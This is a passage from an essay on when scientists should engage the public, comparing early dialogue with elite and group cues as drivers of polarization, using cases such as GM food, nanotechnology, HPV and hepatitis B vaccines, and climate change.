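# When scientists engage the public, and whether the debate over AI risk has already hardened

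## What early engagement means and how to tell that a debate has hardened

In public engagement with science, experts and lay people discuss a technology in an organized setting, such as a citizens' jury, a workshop, or a conference where lay people question researchers. Many scholars of science and society think such engagement works best early, before people have made up their minds. If they are right, there is a period when engagement can shape opinion about a new technology, and that period eventually ends. Does such a period exist, and has it already ended for artificial intelligence (AI)?

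Four older technologies offer evidence. Genetically modified (GM) food comes from crops or animals whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Fracking, short for hydraulic fracturing, frees oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock until it cracks. Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Experts talked with the public at a different point in each case, and the arguments that followed also differed. AI risk, the newest of these subjects, is the danger that AI systems could do severe harm, up to human extinction, through misuse or because people lose control of them.

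A rival school thinks timing matters much less than who takes which side. On this view, people look to politicians and other prominent figures to learn where their group stands, which researchers call following elite cues. They also tend to judge risks in ways that fit their social group's values, which researchers call cultural cognition. If these two tendencies explain most of how people form opinions, a well-run workshop held ten years early achieves little, because the first famous politician to pick a side can undo its effect.

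### Why dialogue replaced the lecture

*A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) sorts more than a hundred methods of engagement by the direction in which information flows. In communication, it flows from the organizers to the public, as with a leaflet. In consultation, it flows from the public to the organizers, as with an opinion poll. Only in participation does it flow both ways, so that the discussion can change minds on either side. Rowe and Frewer call all three "engagement". Limiting the word to participation fits the claim about timing better, because the claim's supporters have dialogue in mind, and sending out a leaflet early would not test it.

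Official usage is looser still. Weingart, Joubert and Connoway (2021), in *Public engagement with science*, quote a British government department that in 2008 stretched the term to cover science festivals, museums and cafes. *Frames and comparators*, an article on synthetic biology, also distinguishes organized exercises from the unplanned arguments people have in newspapers and at home. A few dozen people in a room are not the public, so anyone who says that an exercise shaped national opinion needs to explain how it reached the nation, perhaps through press coverage or a changed policy.

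The turn to dialogue was a reaction against the deficit model, the assumption that people oppose a technology because they don't know enough about it, and that teaching them would therefore overcome their opposition. A 1985 report for the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, told scientists that promoting public understanding was part of their job. *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004) describes the campaigns that followed and how little trust they won, with disputes over mad cow disease, GM crops and mobile phones flaring up in the 1990s. In 2000 a House of Lords committee detected "a new mood for dialogue", and official language changed accordingly.

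The model also described people poorly. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries that quizzed people on scientific facts and asked for their views. After allowing for age, sex and education, it found that people who scored one standard deviation above average on the quiz were only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable in their views. For general scientific knowledge and attitudes to science in general, the figure was 0.14. General scientific knowledge had roughly no relation to views on GM food, but knowledge of biology and genetics had a small positive one.

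*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that better-informed people were more favourable to science in all but one of 144 countries. But these are correlations, most of them small, and they don't show whether teaching someone about science would change their attitude. The US National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) calls the deficit model wrong. People may already understand what scientists know and still disagree, because they also weigh their own goals, needs and values.

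### How early is early?

Upstream engagement is public engagement held while research is young, before products, investments or organized opposition exist. The term compares innovation to a river that starts in the laboratory. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement "upstream"?*, warn that this comparison is too simple, since technology and society shape each other at every stage. They also report three senses in which two British academies considered nanotechnology upstream in 2004: major funding decisions still lay ahead, the more radical effects were hypothetical, and the subject had barely entered public discussion. A technology can be upstream in one sense but not another, since it may attract enormous investment before most people have heard of it.

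Supporters hope that early talk will influence decisions and head off polarization. "That, at least, is the theory," Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon add.

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the problem behind this hope in 1980. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to steer early on, before its effects are known, but hard to steer by the time they are. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now the harms are obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them as well.

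Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) recounts how later writers on responsible innovation proposed upstream engagement as another way out, because a wide range of people thinking about a technology early may spot trouble that its developers miss. Croy thinks the dilemma is too stark, because people learn about a technology's effects gradually. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the petrol car. If Croy is right, there is a middle period in which people know something about the effects and can still change something.

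Engagement has a similar timing problem. According to *Precaution, Responsible Innovation and Beyond*, an article on agricultural biotechnology, few people take an interest in a technology that has no applications yet. They become interested once it affects daily life or fills the news, but by then its path is usually fixed. *Using qualitative research methods in biomedical innovation*, which deals with laboratory-grown blood, adds that people's positions may also have hardened by then. Together, these points place the most useful period for engagement somewhat later than the word "upstream" suggests, and that period may be short.

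To compare cases, one has to date the engagement. A scale of four steps will do:

1. Before products exist. Research is young and nobody can yet buy or use the technology. Upstream engagement in the strict sense belongs here.
2. After research is established but before wide use. Laboratories have funding and the first products may be on sale, but most people have not met the technology.
3. After wide use. People eat it, live beside it or work with it, and companies have money tied up in it.
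4. After organized opposition. Campaigns, boycotts or political parties have given people a side to join.

The last step can come out of order, since opponents sometimes organize while a technology is still in the laboratory. The step begins when opponents can mobilize people well beyond their own membership. A single campaign group with a press release is not enough, because by that standard almost every technology would start at step four. Opponents had already reached this stage by the time of Britain's GM Nation? debate in 2003. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon note that many of those who took part in its open activities already held firm positions. According to the National Academies, research is still needed on how much scientists can achieve by talking at that stage.

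### Settled is not the same as split

In 2004, the two British academies called for a debate on nanotechnology before "deeply entrenched or polarised positions appear", as quoted by Wilsdon and Willis. They were right to list entrenchment, or hardening, separately from polarization, because either can happen without the other. Opinion has hardened when people have a view, keep it over time and no longer change it when they hear something new. It has polarized when opposed groups, usually party supporters, hold views that are far apart or moving apart.

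| | Groups hold similar views | Groups hold views far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion still open | Few people have thought about the technology, and supporters of every party give much the same tentative answers. | Party supporters answer differently, but many would change their answer after a good argument or a new signal. |
| Opinion settled | Nearly everyone holds the same view, for or against, and keeps it. | Each camp has its view, keeps it and discounts what the other camp offers. |

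The usual headline figure is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer. The size of the gap does not prove whether opinion has hardened. People may still change their minds when the gap is wide, and a public that overwhelmingly rejects a food may no longer be open to persuasion even though the gap is narrow.

Polarization can be measured in several ways, and the measures need not agree. In *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) used two decades of American surveys to track it in four ways.

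Spread is how far apart the answers lie, measured by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean answer. Two-peakedness is how much people gather in two camps with few in between. DiMaggio and colleagues measure it with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the variance squared, minus 3. A bell curve scores 0 and an even split into two camps scores −2. Suppose 100 people answer on a scale from 1 to 5. If 50 choose 1 and 50 choose 5, the variance is 4 and the kurtosis is −2. If 50 choose 2 and 50 choose 4, the kurtosis is still −2 but the variance drops to 1, because the two camps are fairly close together. If 20 people choose each answer, the variance is 2 and the kurtosis is −1.3, so people disagree a lot but don't form two camps.

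Linkage is how well people's views on one issue predict their views on others. DiMaggio and colleagues measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0, for unrelated answers, to 1. To show why linkage matters, they imagine that everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks the extreme by tossing a coin. Each issue would look as polarized as possible, but no lasting camps could form, because opponents on one question would be allies on the next about half the time.

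They argue that gaps between groups matter most when each group also agrees within itself. A 20-point partisan gap can mean 90 percent versus 70, or 60 percent versus 40. In the second case, both parties are divided internally, so nobody can claim to speak for either one.

Whether a debate seems to have hardened depends on what is measured. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007), in *Partisans without constraint*, report that Americans' attitudes had become no more spread out over two or three decades, while the electorate had become more partisan. The finding is too old to describe today's parties, but in general people can sort themselves by party without anyone moving to an extreme.

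### Five marks of a hardened debate

A debate has hardened to the extent that it shows these marks:

1. Few people lack an opinion.
2. Gaps between groups are large and growing.
3. Individuals give the same answer over time.
4. Views on the issue line up with party and with each other.
5. New information and new signals no longer move people.

Group gaps and party alignment are, strictly, signs of polarization. They also help show whether a debate has hardened, because party loyalty tends to last and can stabilize the views people tie to it. But they are not enough on their own. If party gaps are wide but people keep changing their answers, the debate is polarized but has not hardened. Opinion has hardened when almost everybody has an opinion, keeps it and ignores new arguments, regardless of party alignment. All five signs are matters of degree, so it makes sense to compare this year with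 last year, or AI with an older dispute.

The number of people a survey records as having no opinion depends on whether it offers "don't know" as an answer. How researchers treat those answers also affects the results. DiMaggio and colleagues excluded them rather than count them as moderate views, reasoning that ignorance does not make anyone moderate. They suspected that uninformed people might be easier to push to an extreme. When a technology is new, percentages based only on people who gave an opinion can make the public look far more decided than it is.

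Measuring whether opinions are stable requires a panel, a survey that returns to the same people, because a national figure can stay at 50 percent for years even if half the country changes sides. The usual statistic is the test-retest correlation, which shows how closely the same people's answers match between two survey waves, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports ten-year correlations of about 0.82 for adults' social ideology and 0.84 for their religious attitudes, which indicate very settled opinion. These figures come from combining several questions and removing measurement error, so a single survey question will score lower even where opinion is just as firm.

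A low correlation between two waves of answers is harder to interpret than a high one. People may be revising their views, or they may have a settled leaning and answer a little differently from day to day. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* tests both explanations on 536 combinations of survey question and panel, and finds that a stable baseline to which people return fits better in the overwhelming majority. Telling the two apart takes at least three waves. If people return to a baseline, their first answer predicts their third about as well as their second does, whereas if they are updating, the second predicts it better. Most questions in such surveys concern familiar matters, though. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) lays out one explanation of the pattern, which is that people form their beliefs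 in their youth and then keep them. Adults who first meet a technology at fifty could not have formed beliefs about it in their youth, so their baseline may come from something else, such as their trust in companies or in government.

A debate shows party alignment when people's views on the technology correlate with the party they support, and their answers to separate questions about it correlate with each other. In an aligned debate, someone who wants strict regulation should also expect more harm and trust the companies less. Issue ownership, the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other, is a weaker sign, because voters may think a party is competent on an issue without agreeing with it.

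Experiments can test whether people are still open to changing their minds. Researchers give randomly chosen participants an argument, a fact or a cue from elites, and compare their answers with those of people who saw nothing. If the answers don't differ, opinion may have hardened or the message may have been unpersuasive, so a single null result is weak evidence of hardening. A shift is also ambiguous, because people with a settled leaning can change their answers briefly and then return to their earlier views. In the more informative experiments, researchers therefore question the same people again weeks later.

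## The case for engaging the public before positions form

People tried upstream engagement long before it had a name, and most of the early attempts failed to influence anyone in power. Its supporters based their case on those failures and on the dispute over GM crops.

### How the idea developed

Weingart and colleagues trace the demand for engagement to technology assessment and a loss of faith in experts. Technology assessment is the practice of studying a technology's likely effects to help governments decide what to do about it. The loss of faith began with nuclear energy around 1969. In 1973, the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Wilsdon and Willis recount that the committee called for a voluntary pause in some of the research, but its members were eleven male scientists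 who all worked in the field.

At a 1994 conference on plant biotechnology in Britain, a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts over three days in front of more than 300 people. The organizers had no clear way of getting the panel's conclusions into policy, and one commentator called the event admirable but a political dead end. The Dutch did better with constructive technology assessment, which brings social values into the design of a technology, because the results went to the government.

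Wilsdon and Willis wrote their pamphlet for the think tank Demos in the summer of 2004, just after the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their report on nanotechnology. The British government put the word "upstream" into its ten-year science strategy the same year. According to Wilsdon and Willis, policymakers were desperate to stop nanotechnology from becoming "the next GM".

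Supporters later lost some of their confidence. The Soft Machines blog post *Uncertainties about public engagement* describes a follow-up report from Demos as much less certain in tone. In *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* (2014), Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon admit that advocates of engagement could be accused of promising too much, and they call engagement necessary but insufficient for opening up science.

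### The argument step by step

People who have barely heard of a technology have little reason to defend a view of it. They haven't joined a campaign, taken a job in the industry or told their friends where they stand, so they can still weigh what an expert or a neighbour tells them. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed 24 people with a stake in the nanotechnology debate, including scientists, officials and campaigners. Some thought public opinion was still at this stage. But if people's views are still open when they attend a workshop, newspapers and politicians can also sway them afterwards.

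Supporters also think experts misjudge what people want to discuss. Wilsdon and Willis cite research from Lancaster University that compared attitudes to GM and information technology. Policymakers tended to ask what the risks were. The public asked that too, but also wanted to know what unforeseen effects there might be, who would take charge if they occurred, and whether those people could be trusted. Wilsdon and Willis add questions about purpose and ownership, such as who needs the technology and who gains from it.

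For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed people who had helped to shape British regulation of GM crops. The official advisory committee judged each crop separately, for its risks to health and the environment. People could not raise other complaints with the committee: that companies were taking control of food, that shoppers would lose choice or that the government had already decided. Kearnes and colleagues think the dispute over safety became a stand-in for these complaints, which would explain why official assurances of safety did not calm it.

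Even some scientific questions were nobody's responsibility. A former chairman said that a single insect-resistant crop would probably do little harm to birds because it would cover only a small part of the country, but that the impact would be enormous if every farm grew such crops. There was no mechanism for adding the effects together.

Early answers can still change the research. Wilsdon and Willis thought nanotechnology in 2004 was roughly where biotechnology had been around 1980, with its form and uses undecided. In *Not by experts alone*, Sarewitz (2010) offers nuclear power as a warning. The US government and industry embraced it with little democratic debate and made poor technical choices in the rush of the mid-1960s. Costs then soared, and the public turned against it.

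Sarewitz contrasts this with research on stem cells from human embryos, which Americans fought over before it had cured anyone. President Bush restricted public funding and President Obama expanded it within limits, while scientists developed a wider range of approaches. Sarewitz considers that a gain, though he calls the debate "vicious". The example supports the claim that early argument can change science, but not the hope that it keeps a subject out of party politics.

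The British debate over human embryo research is a more favourable example for supporters of early engagement. It began early, with a government committee in the 1980s, and kept pace with the science. Wilsdon and Willis report a widespread feeling that it "worked" where the debate over GM failed. But the two technologies differ in so many ways that the early start may not explain the different outcomes.

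Finally, late consultation can damage trust. Once companies have invested and regulators have settled on an approach, asking people what they think can look like a search for consent. Wilsdon and Willis complain that British ministers never made clear how they would use the results of their 2003 debate on GM. Wynne (2006) argues in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* that institutions trying to win back public confidence through dialogue keep blaming mistrust on some shortcoming of the public and leave their own culture out of the discussion, though it may be part of the cause. If so, consultation damages trust when the institution has already made up its mind. This is more likely when consultation comes late, because commitments build up over time, but a government that consults early with its mind made up should expect distrust too.

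### What engagement is for

In 2021 Dietram Scheufele and three colleagues published an article in the journal PNAS on public engagement over CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. It set out seven goals, which Calice, Beets and colleagues (2022), in *Public engagement*, go through one by one:

1. avoiding controversy
2. educating the public
3. building people's capacity for democratic debate
4. bringing in voices that would otherwise go unheard
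5. gathering views on questions of value
6. steering innovation responsibly
7. shaping policy

Most goals of public engagement serve one of three purposes: winning acceptance, learning from the public, or making decisions democratically legitimate. Shaping policy can serve any of the three.

Organizers who want to win acceptance expect opposition to fade, so they predict less polarization. The British strategy of 2004 recommended early debate partly to keep public scepticism from holding technologies back later. But educating people into agreement relies on the deficit model, for which the evidence is poor. Calice and colleagues also warn that avoiding controversy by telling people less about risks and benefits is ethically dubious and could hinder deliberation.

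Learning from the public might reduce polarization indirectly. Suppose developers hear early on that farmers object to one company controlling the seed, and they license it to everyone. That removes the reason for the objection before anyone has built a campaign on it. This only works if somebody changes the technology or the rules around it. *A decade of public engagement regarding human germline gene editing* reviews 31 engagement studies on changing genes that children would inherit. It concludes that engagement should find out what people value rather than how much they will accept, and that organizers still need to spell out how it would affect society.

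People who lose an argument may accept the decision as legitimate because they had a fair hearing, even if they still think it is wrong. Calice and colleagues say that successful deliberation can make people more tolerant and better informed, which might reduce hostility between two camps without narrowing their disagreement. Including neglected groups could even increase the visible disagreement. Wilsdon and Willis call consensus a "mythical end-point". An early exercise can therefore teach developers a great deal and earn the respect of everyone involved, but opinion may still polarize afterwards.

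Organizers of public engagement often mix two purposes. Some of the people whom Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed wanted to open the research agenda to the public, while others wanted scientists to "get in first" with the facts. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon doubt that one exercise could do both. They also fear that officials will start to blame opposition on too little dialogue, as they used to blame it on too little knowledge.

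### Can people discuss something they have never heard of?

Early engagement is pointless if people can't form views on an unfamiliar subject. The two academies tested this on a small scale during their nanotechnology inquiry, with a survey and two workshops. Few people in the survey knew what nanotechnology was, and those who did were fairly positive. In the workshops, where a scientist answered questions, participants were enthusiastic about the benefits but also worried about long-term risks and control. So people can form views within a single meeting, though what they say may depend on how the organizers present the subject.

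John (2026), in *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening*, bases an objection on that dependence. Lay people who discuss a new technology rely on experts to brief them, and no briefing can include everything. John's example is cancer screening, which may widen health inequalities because some social classes take it up more than others. If an expert leaves this out, participants who would have cared about it will probably never bring it up, and the organizers will wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter to the public. John doubts that anyone can fully remove this risk, and proposes more public deliberation on mundane matters such as screening. The results could then inform decisions on contested technologies.

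Wilsdon and Willis partly answer John's objection by proposing that the public help choose the questions. Sarewitz adds that nobody is an expert on the future of an emerging technology, so lay people are at less of a disadvantage than they seem. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because people can't ask about an effect they don't suspect. The objection weakens as people become familiar with a technology, which is a reason not to engage them at the earliest possible moment.

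### Might engagement create the worry it looks for?

One official told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that the media might seize on an early dialogue and turn it "alarmist". *A typology of community and stakeholder engagement based on documented examples* describes a similar problem in the Florida Keys, where a publicity campaign before the authorities' planned field trials of a new mosquito control method alerted opponents and fuelled their movement. But in Queensland, Australia, scientists built trust by giving public presentations, and publicity in Brazil helped people understand the reason for mosquito releases in their neighbourhood.

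Supporters of upstream engagement can fairly say that the Florida campaign was one-way persuasion, which they don't recommend. But the presentations in Queensland were also meant to inform and influence, and they went well, so the method alone can't explain the backlash. A meeting also doesn't necessarily cause the worry that follows it. People may have found a reason for concern that would have emerged anyway, later and with worse consequences. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon wrote in 2007 that researchers knew very little about whether dialogue raises or lowers participants' fears. InSight+ (2016) reports that social scientists studying synthetic biology at the University of Nottingham saw arguments both for raising a subject before the public has noticed it and for waiting.

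### Small panels and large publics

Panels are too small to change national opinion directly, and the people who take part are rarely typical of the public. Hamilton (2021) reports in *Human genome editing requires difficult conversations between science and society* that most science engagement events draw small, highly selective audiences. Scheufele reviewed consensus conferences and similar meetings in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?* and found that most had fallen short of their supporters' hopes or had even harmed productive debate. Bauer and Bogner (2020) found in *Let’s (not) talk about synthetic biology* that synthetic biology, the redesign of living things for new purposes, still lacked a broad public debate after a decade of engagement events.

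The best reply is that a panel can affect the whole nation without persuading it. If it leads a research council to fund different work, even people who never heard of the panel live with a different technology. This only works if the panel's results reach someone who can act on them, and those of the 1994 British conference did not.

Engagement can also spread through organizations. Before the academies' inquiry, the environmental group Friends of the Earth had done little on nanotechnology, and Britain's National Consumer Council had not looked into it. The inquiry got both involved, which widened the debate but also gave two established organizations knowledge they could later use in a campaign.

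### Listening too little, or too much

Wynne's criticism applies to early exercises as much as to late ones. A campaigner told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that nobody in serious authority intended to change course because of a dialogue. The usual remedy is to tie engagement to particular decisions. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* distinguishes research, regulatory review and deployment as stages that call for different kinds of public input. Sarewitz thinks wise decisions will take more than ad hoc panels. He would make reflection on a technology's future a regular part of research and fund it with a small share of the research budget. Under either proposal, officials would find it harder to shelve the results but could still fail to take them seriously.

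Joyce Tait, who studies how governments regulate the life sciences, worries, by contrast, that engagement modelled on the experience with GM crops will let shifting opinion decide which research goes ahead, without anyone weighing the evidence. Tait (2010), in *The governance of science*, argues that opponents of GM crops refused to consider other views, that journalists reported their actions too uncritically, and that many European governments then kept out crops with no proven harms and considerable benefits. Tait proposes "rules for engagement" that set standards for evidence and encourage people to accommodate each other's views. Tait also wants organizers to ask when one group's values may justly restrict everyone else's choices.

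If Kearnes and colleagues are right that much of the GM dispute was about control and choice, better evidence on safety would not have ended it. But Tait's question about restricting other people's choices is still a good one, because Wilsdon and Willis want engagement to shape decisions and not merely inform them, and a small group with that much influence could block a product that many others want. Giving a panel more power makes it harder to dismiss as a token gesture, but it also matters more who sits on the panel and who chose them.

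### What the argument predicts

Experts engaged the public on GM food and fracking after companies had committed themselves to the technology. If the upstream argument is right, opinion on both should have hardened or polarized, safety assurances should have done little to change it, and many people should have thought the consultations came too late to matter. Dialogue on nanotechnology and geoengineering began while research was at an early stage, so people should have stayed open to new information as they learned about the technology, and supporters of different parties should have kept fairly similar views.

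The argument for engaging early fails if opinion on nanotechnology or geoengineering hardened and divided anyway, or if opinion on GM food or fracking stayed open and undivided even though engagement came late. A supporter could always defend the argument by saying that an early exercise that didn't work was not real engagement. To prevent that, any two-way exercise held before wide use and organized opposition should count as early engagement, whatever the outcome.

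A more cautious version of the claim is that early engagement prevents polarization only when officials change a research plan, funding decision or rule because of what the public told them. Testing this requires finding cases where officials made such a change. If opinion polarized anyway, the cautious version is wrong too.

People can't be divided over a technology they have never heard of, which complicates the comparison. Calm public opinion on nanotechnology would support the argument for early engagement only if many people knew what it was and had been given some reason to disagree about it.

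## The case that party and group signals matter more than timing

The rival school argues that debate over a technology turns bitter when politicians pick a fight over it, and otherwise can stay calm. Few people can check for themselves whether a gene, a particle or a gas well is dangerous, so they rely on someone they trust, usually someone who shares their values or leads their party. When the people trusted by one side contradict those trusted by the other, their followers split too.

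### From a politician's message to a survey answer

The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known version of the mechanism in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People have to receive a message, which means hearing and understanding it, before they can accept or reject it. Those who follow politics receive far more messages than those who don't. People tend to reject messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they notice the clash, and they often notice it because they recognize the speaker as someone from the other side. The messages they accept build up in memory, and many contradict each other. When an interviewer asks a question, people answer from whichever messages come to mind, which is one reason the same person may answer differently a month later.

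The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. Suppose the leader of Party A attacks a new technology, and supporters of Party B respond as in these invented figures. Those who ignore politics have a 10 percent chance of receiving the attack and a 90 percent chance of then accepting it, so 9 percent change their minds. Those who pay some attention have a 50 percent chance of receiving it and a 60 percent chance of then accepting it, so 30 percent change their minds. Almost all of those who follow politics most closely receive it, but only 10 percent of recipients accept it, so about 9 percent change their minds.

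If Party B's leader now defends the technology, attentive people in both parties hear both leaders, believe their own and move apart, while inattentive people barely notice. If both leaders praised it instead, attentive people in both parties would move in the same direction. Zaller's account therefore predicts that a split between leaders will show up first and most strongly among people who follow politics.

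In *A Cooling Climate for Change*, Guber (2013) found from Gallup surveys that Democrats and Republicans sorted themselves into opposing camps on global warming only as they learned about the issue and became familiar with elite cues. The political science blog The Monkey Cage published graphs (*You Want More Epistemic Closure?*, 2011) in which better-educated liberals and conservatives were further apart on global warming than less-educated ones. Cues may not fully explain this pattern, since committed partisans may also be keener to read about a subject their party cares about. But the pattern counts against the deficit model, which implies that people should agree more as they learn more.

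### Cultural cognition and the "polluted" environment

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, focuses on social groups rather than party leaders. One person's opinion of a vaccine mandate has almost no effect on whether it passes, but that person could lose friends by disagreeing with their group. People therefore feel pressure to see risks as their group does, both to keep their friends and to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing with people they respect. Kahan thinks skilled reasoners conform more, because they are better at finding reasons to believe what their group believes.

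Relying on one's group usually works well. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, point out that every large group includes some people who know the science and whom the others trust, so groups with very different values usually arrive at the same facts. They call the channels through which people learn what experts know the "science communication environment". It becomes "polluted" when a position on a risk becomes a sign of group membership. Parents who would normally rely on their doctor's opinion of a vaccine for their child then use that opinion to decide whether to trust the doctor.

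Kahan and Landrum argue that no risk is bound to become divisive, because the risks that divide people vary enormously between places and periods. A risk can also become divisive without a politician's involvement. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, showed people a message modelled on commentary that treats resistance to vaccines as part of a general hostility to science. Those people showed signs of dividing over vaccines along the same lines as over climate change and the legalization of marijuana. Kahan also ran experiments on nanotechnology and geoengineering.

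### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted cancers

Kahan's best-known example compares the hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines in the United States. Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV in the cervix. In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, Kahan (2013) asks why only the HPV vaccine caused a political fight.

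| | Hepatitis B | HPV |
|---|---|---|
| Early recommendation | Boys and girls, in the 1990s | Girls aged 11 to 12, in 2006 |
| Route to school mandates | State health officials updated their lists | The manufacturer lobbied state legislatures |
| Parents' likely first source | Their child's doctor | Partisan news |
| Outcome | No political controversy and about 90 percent coverage | Legislative mandates failed in every state but one, and by 2013 only 33 percent of girls and 7 percent of boys had completed the course |

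Merck, which made the first HPV vaccine, asked the US Food and Drug Administration for fast-track approval. Only treatments for serious diseases qualified, so the application covered only women, who were at risk of cervical cancer. Kahan and Landrum describe the headlines that followed about a "promiscuity" vaccine for young girls. Merck then antagonized religious conservatives by paying for a lobbying campaign by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. The company also agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered that girls be vaccinated before they could enrol in school. Journalists uncovered the contributions, and the legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it.

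Merck was in a hurry because a rival vaccine was on its way. Kahan thinks that if the company had waited three years, regulators would have approved both vaccines for boys and girls, and parents would have heard about them from their doctors. Religious groups had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval as long as legislation didn't make it compulsory.

In a 2010 experiment, Kahan and colleagues sorted people by their values and gave them arguments about the HPV vaccine. People who valued traditional gender roles and individual autonomy tended to think the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, while people with more egalitarian and collective values tended to think the opposite. Some participants saw the arguments attributed to fictional public health experts. When the expert who seemed to share each group's values argued for the position that group was expected to hold,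 the groups moved further apart. When the experts swapped positions, the disagreement disappeared.

This is good evidence that it matters who speaks. But the experiment didn't vary who spoke first, so the claim about parents' first source rests mostly on comparing two vaccines that differed in several ways. Kahan and Landrum also report that balanced information moved the groups further apart, which suggests that the subject itself caused some of the trouble. A shot for an 11-year-old girl is a more obvious reminder of sex than one for a baby. The Cultural Cognition Project replies that every argument against HPV vaccination works just as well against hepatitis B vaccination. That may be true, but parents who never connected the baby's shot with sex had no reason to make those arguments.

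Kahan credits the calm over the hepatitis B vaccine to its introduction through routine administration, and public dialogue plays no part in his explanation. If he is right, a new medical technology can avoid polarization without upstream engagement. Timing matters here only in that Merck's HPV campaign reached parents before their doctors did. The administrative route also has a democratic drawback. Health boards avoided conflict partly because they were insulated from politics, and people who want engagement to make decisions legitimate are unlikely to be satisfied with a public that stays calm because it was never consulted.

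Agreement over the hepatitis B vaccine didn't last, either. In December 2025 a federal advisory panel, whose members Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had appointed, voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the vaccine for newborns whose mothers test negative, according to *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025), from the health policy organization KFF. In a January survey (KFF 2026), 85 percent of Democrats but only 61 percent of Republicans were confident that the vaccine is safe for children. At least 80 percent in both parties were confident in the safety of the polio and measles vaccines, which the government still recommended for every child. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn, Partisan Differences* (2025) reports a similar gap in a survey that ended just before the vote,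 with 90 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans, counting independents who lean towards each party, saying they would probably recommend the shot for a newborn in their household.

These surveys don't show when the gap opened, so they can't establish that Kennedy split the public on hepatitis B vaccination, which doctors had recommended for newborns since 1991. The magazine Hep (2026) reports a study of nearly 12.5 million infants in which newborn vaccination fell from 83.5 percent in February 2023 to 73.2 percent in August 2025, so the decline began well before the vote. Disputes over COVID-19 vaccines may have spread to older ones. Whether Kennedy or those disputes caused the split, a generation of quiet acceptance didn't protect hepatitis B vaccination from later politics, which counts against the view that first impressions fix public opinion.

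### What happened to opinion on climate change

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism about climate change, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They then used software to track messages in the news, including cues from each party's politicians. Changes in scepticism were associated with these cues, especially those from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Republican voters were reacting against the other party, doubting the science more as they heard more Democratic support for the issue.

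The fact that the two series move together doesn't prove that Democrats' statements increase scepticism, since Democrats might speak up because scepticism is rising. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment, showing party cues to 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Such an experiment can show that cues change people's answers, but not how much of a 28-year trend they explain.

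If the backlash account is right, the public can split along party lines over an issue even when only one party takes it up. Scientists who win over one party's leaders may lose the other party's voters.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that in the 1990s, before the media presented global warming as a partisan issue, conservatives who followed politics were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Tesler also compared countries, and the United States was the only one where interest in politics predicted both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. The results of a national survey experiment in the same paper suggest that Americans would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted that humans are warming the planet.

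Tesler's comparison with evolution is evidence against a simpler explanation, that conservatives who follow the news are just more hostile to science. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. The results also suggest that growing agreement in Congress would not reduce doubts about evolution, so elite cues don't drive every dispute over science.

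The 1990s figures are a problem for the upstream view. Attentive conservatives started out believing the scientists, and many later stopped. A supporter of early engagement could reply that most people met climate science through the news, so nobody had tried dialogue on a national scale. But the supporter would then be conceding that early acceptance is not enough, and would still have to explain why acceptance that comes from dialogue would hold up better against a hostile party leader.

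Scientists find it harder to undo the division once the parties have split. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports an experiment in which party identity limited the effect of a statement of scientific consensus, at least among well-informed Republicans. On Zaller's account, well-informed people are the best at spotting a message that clashes with their side's views.

### Do parties lead their voters or follow them?

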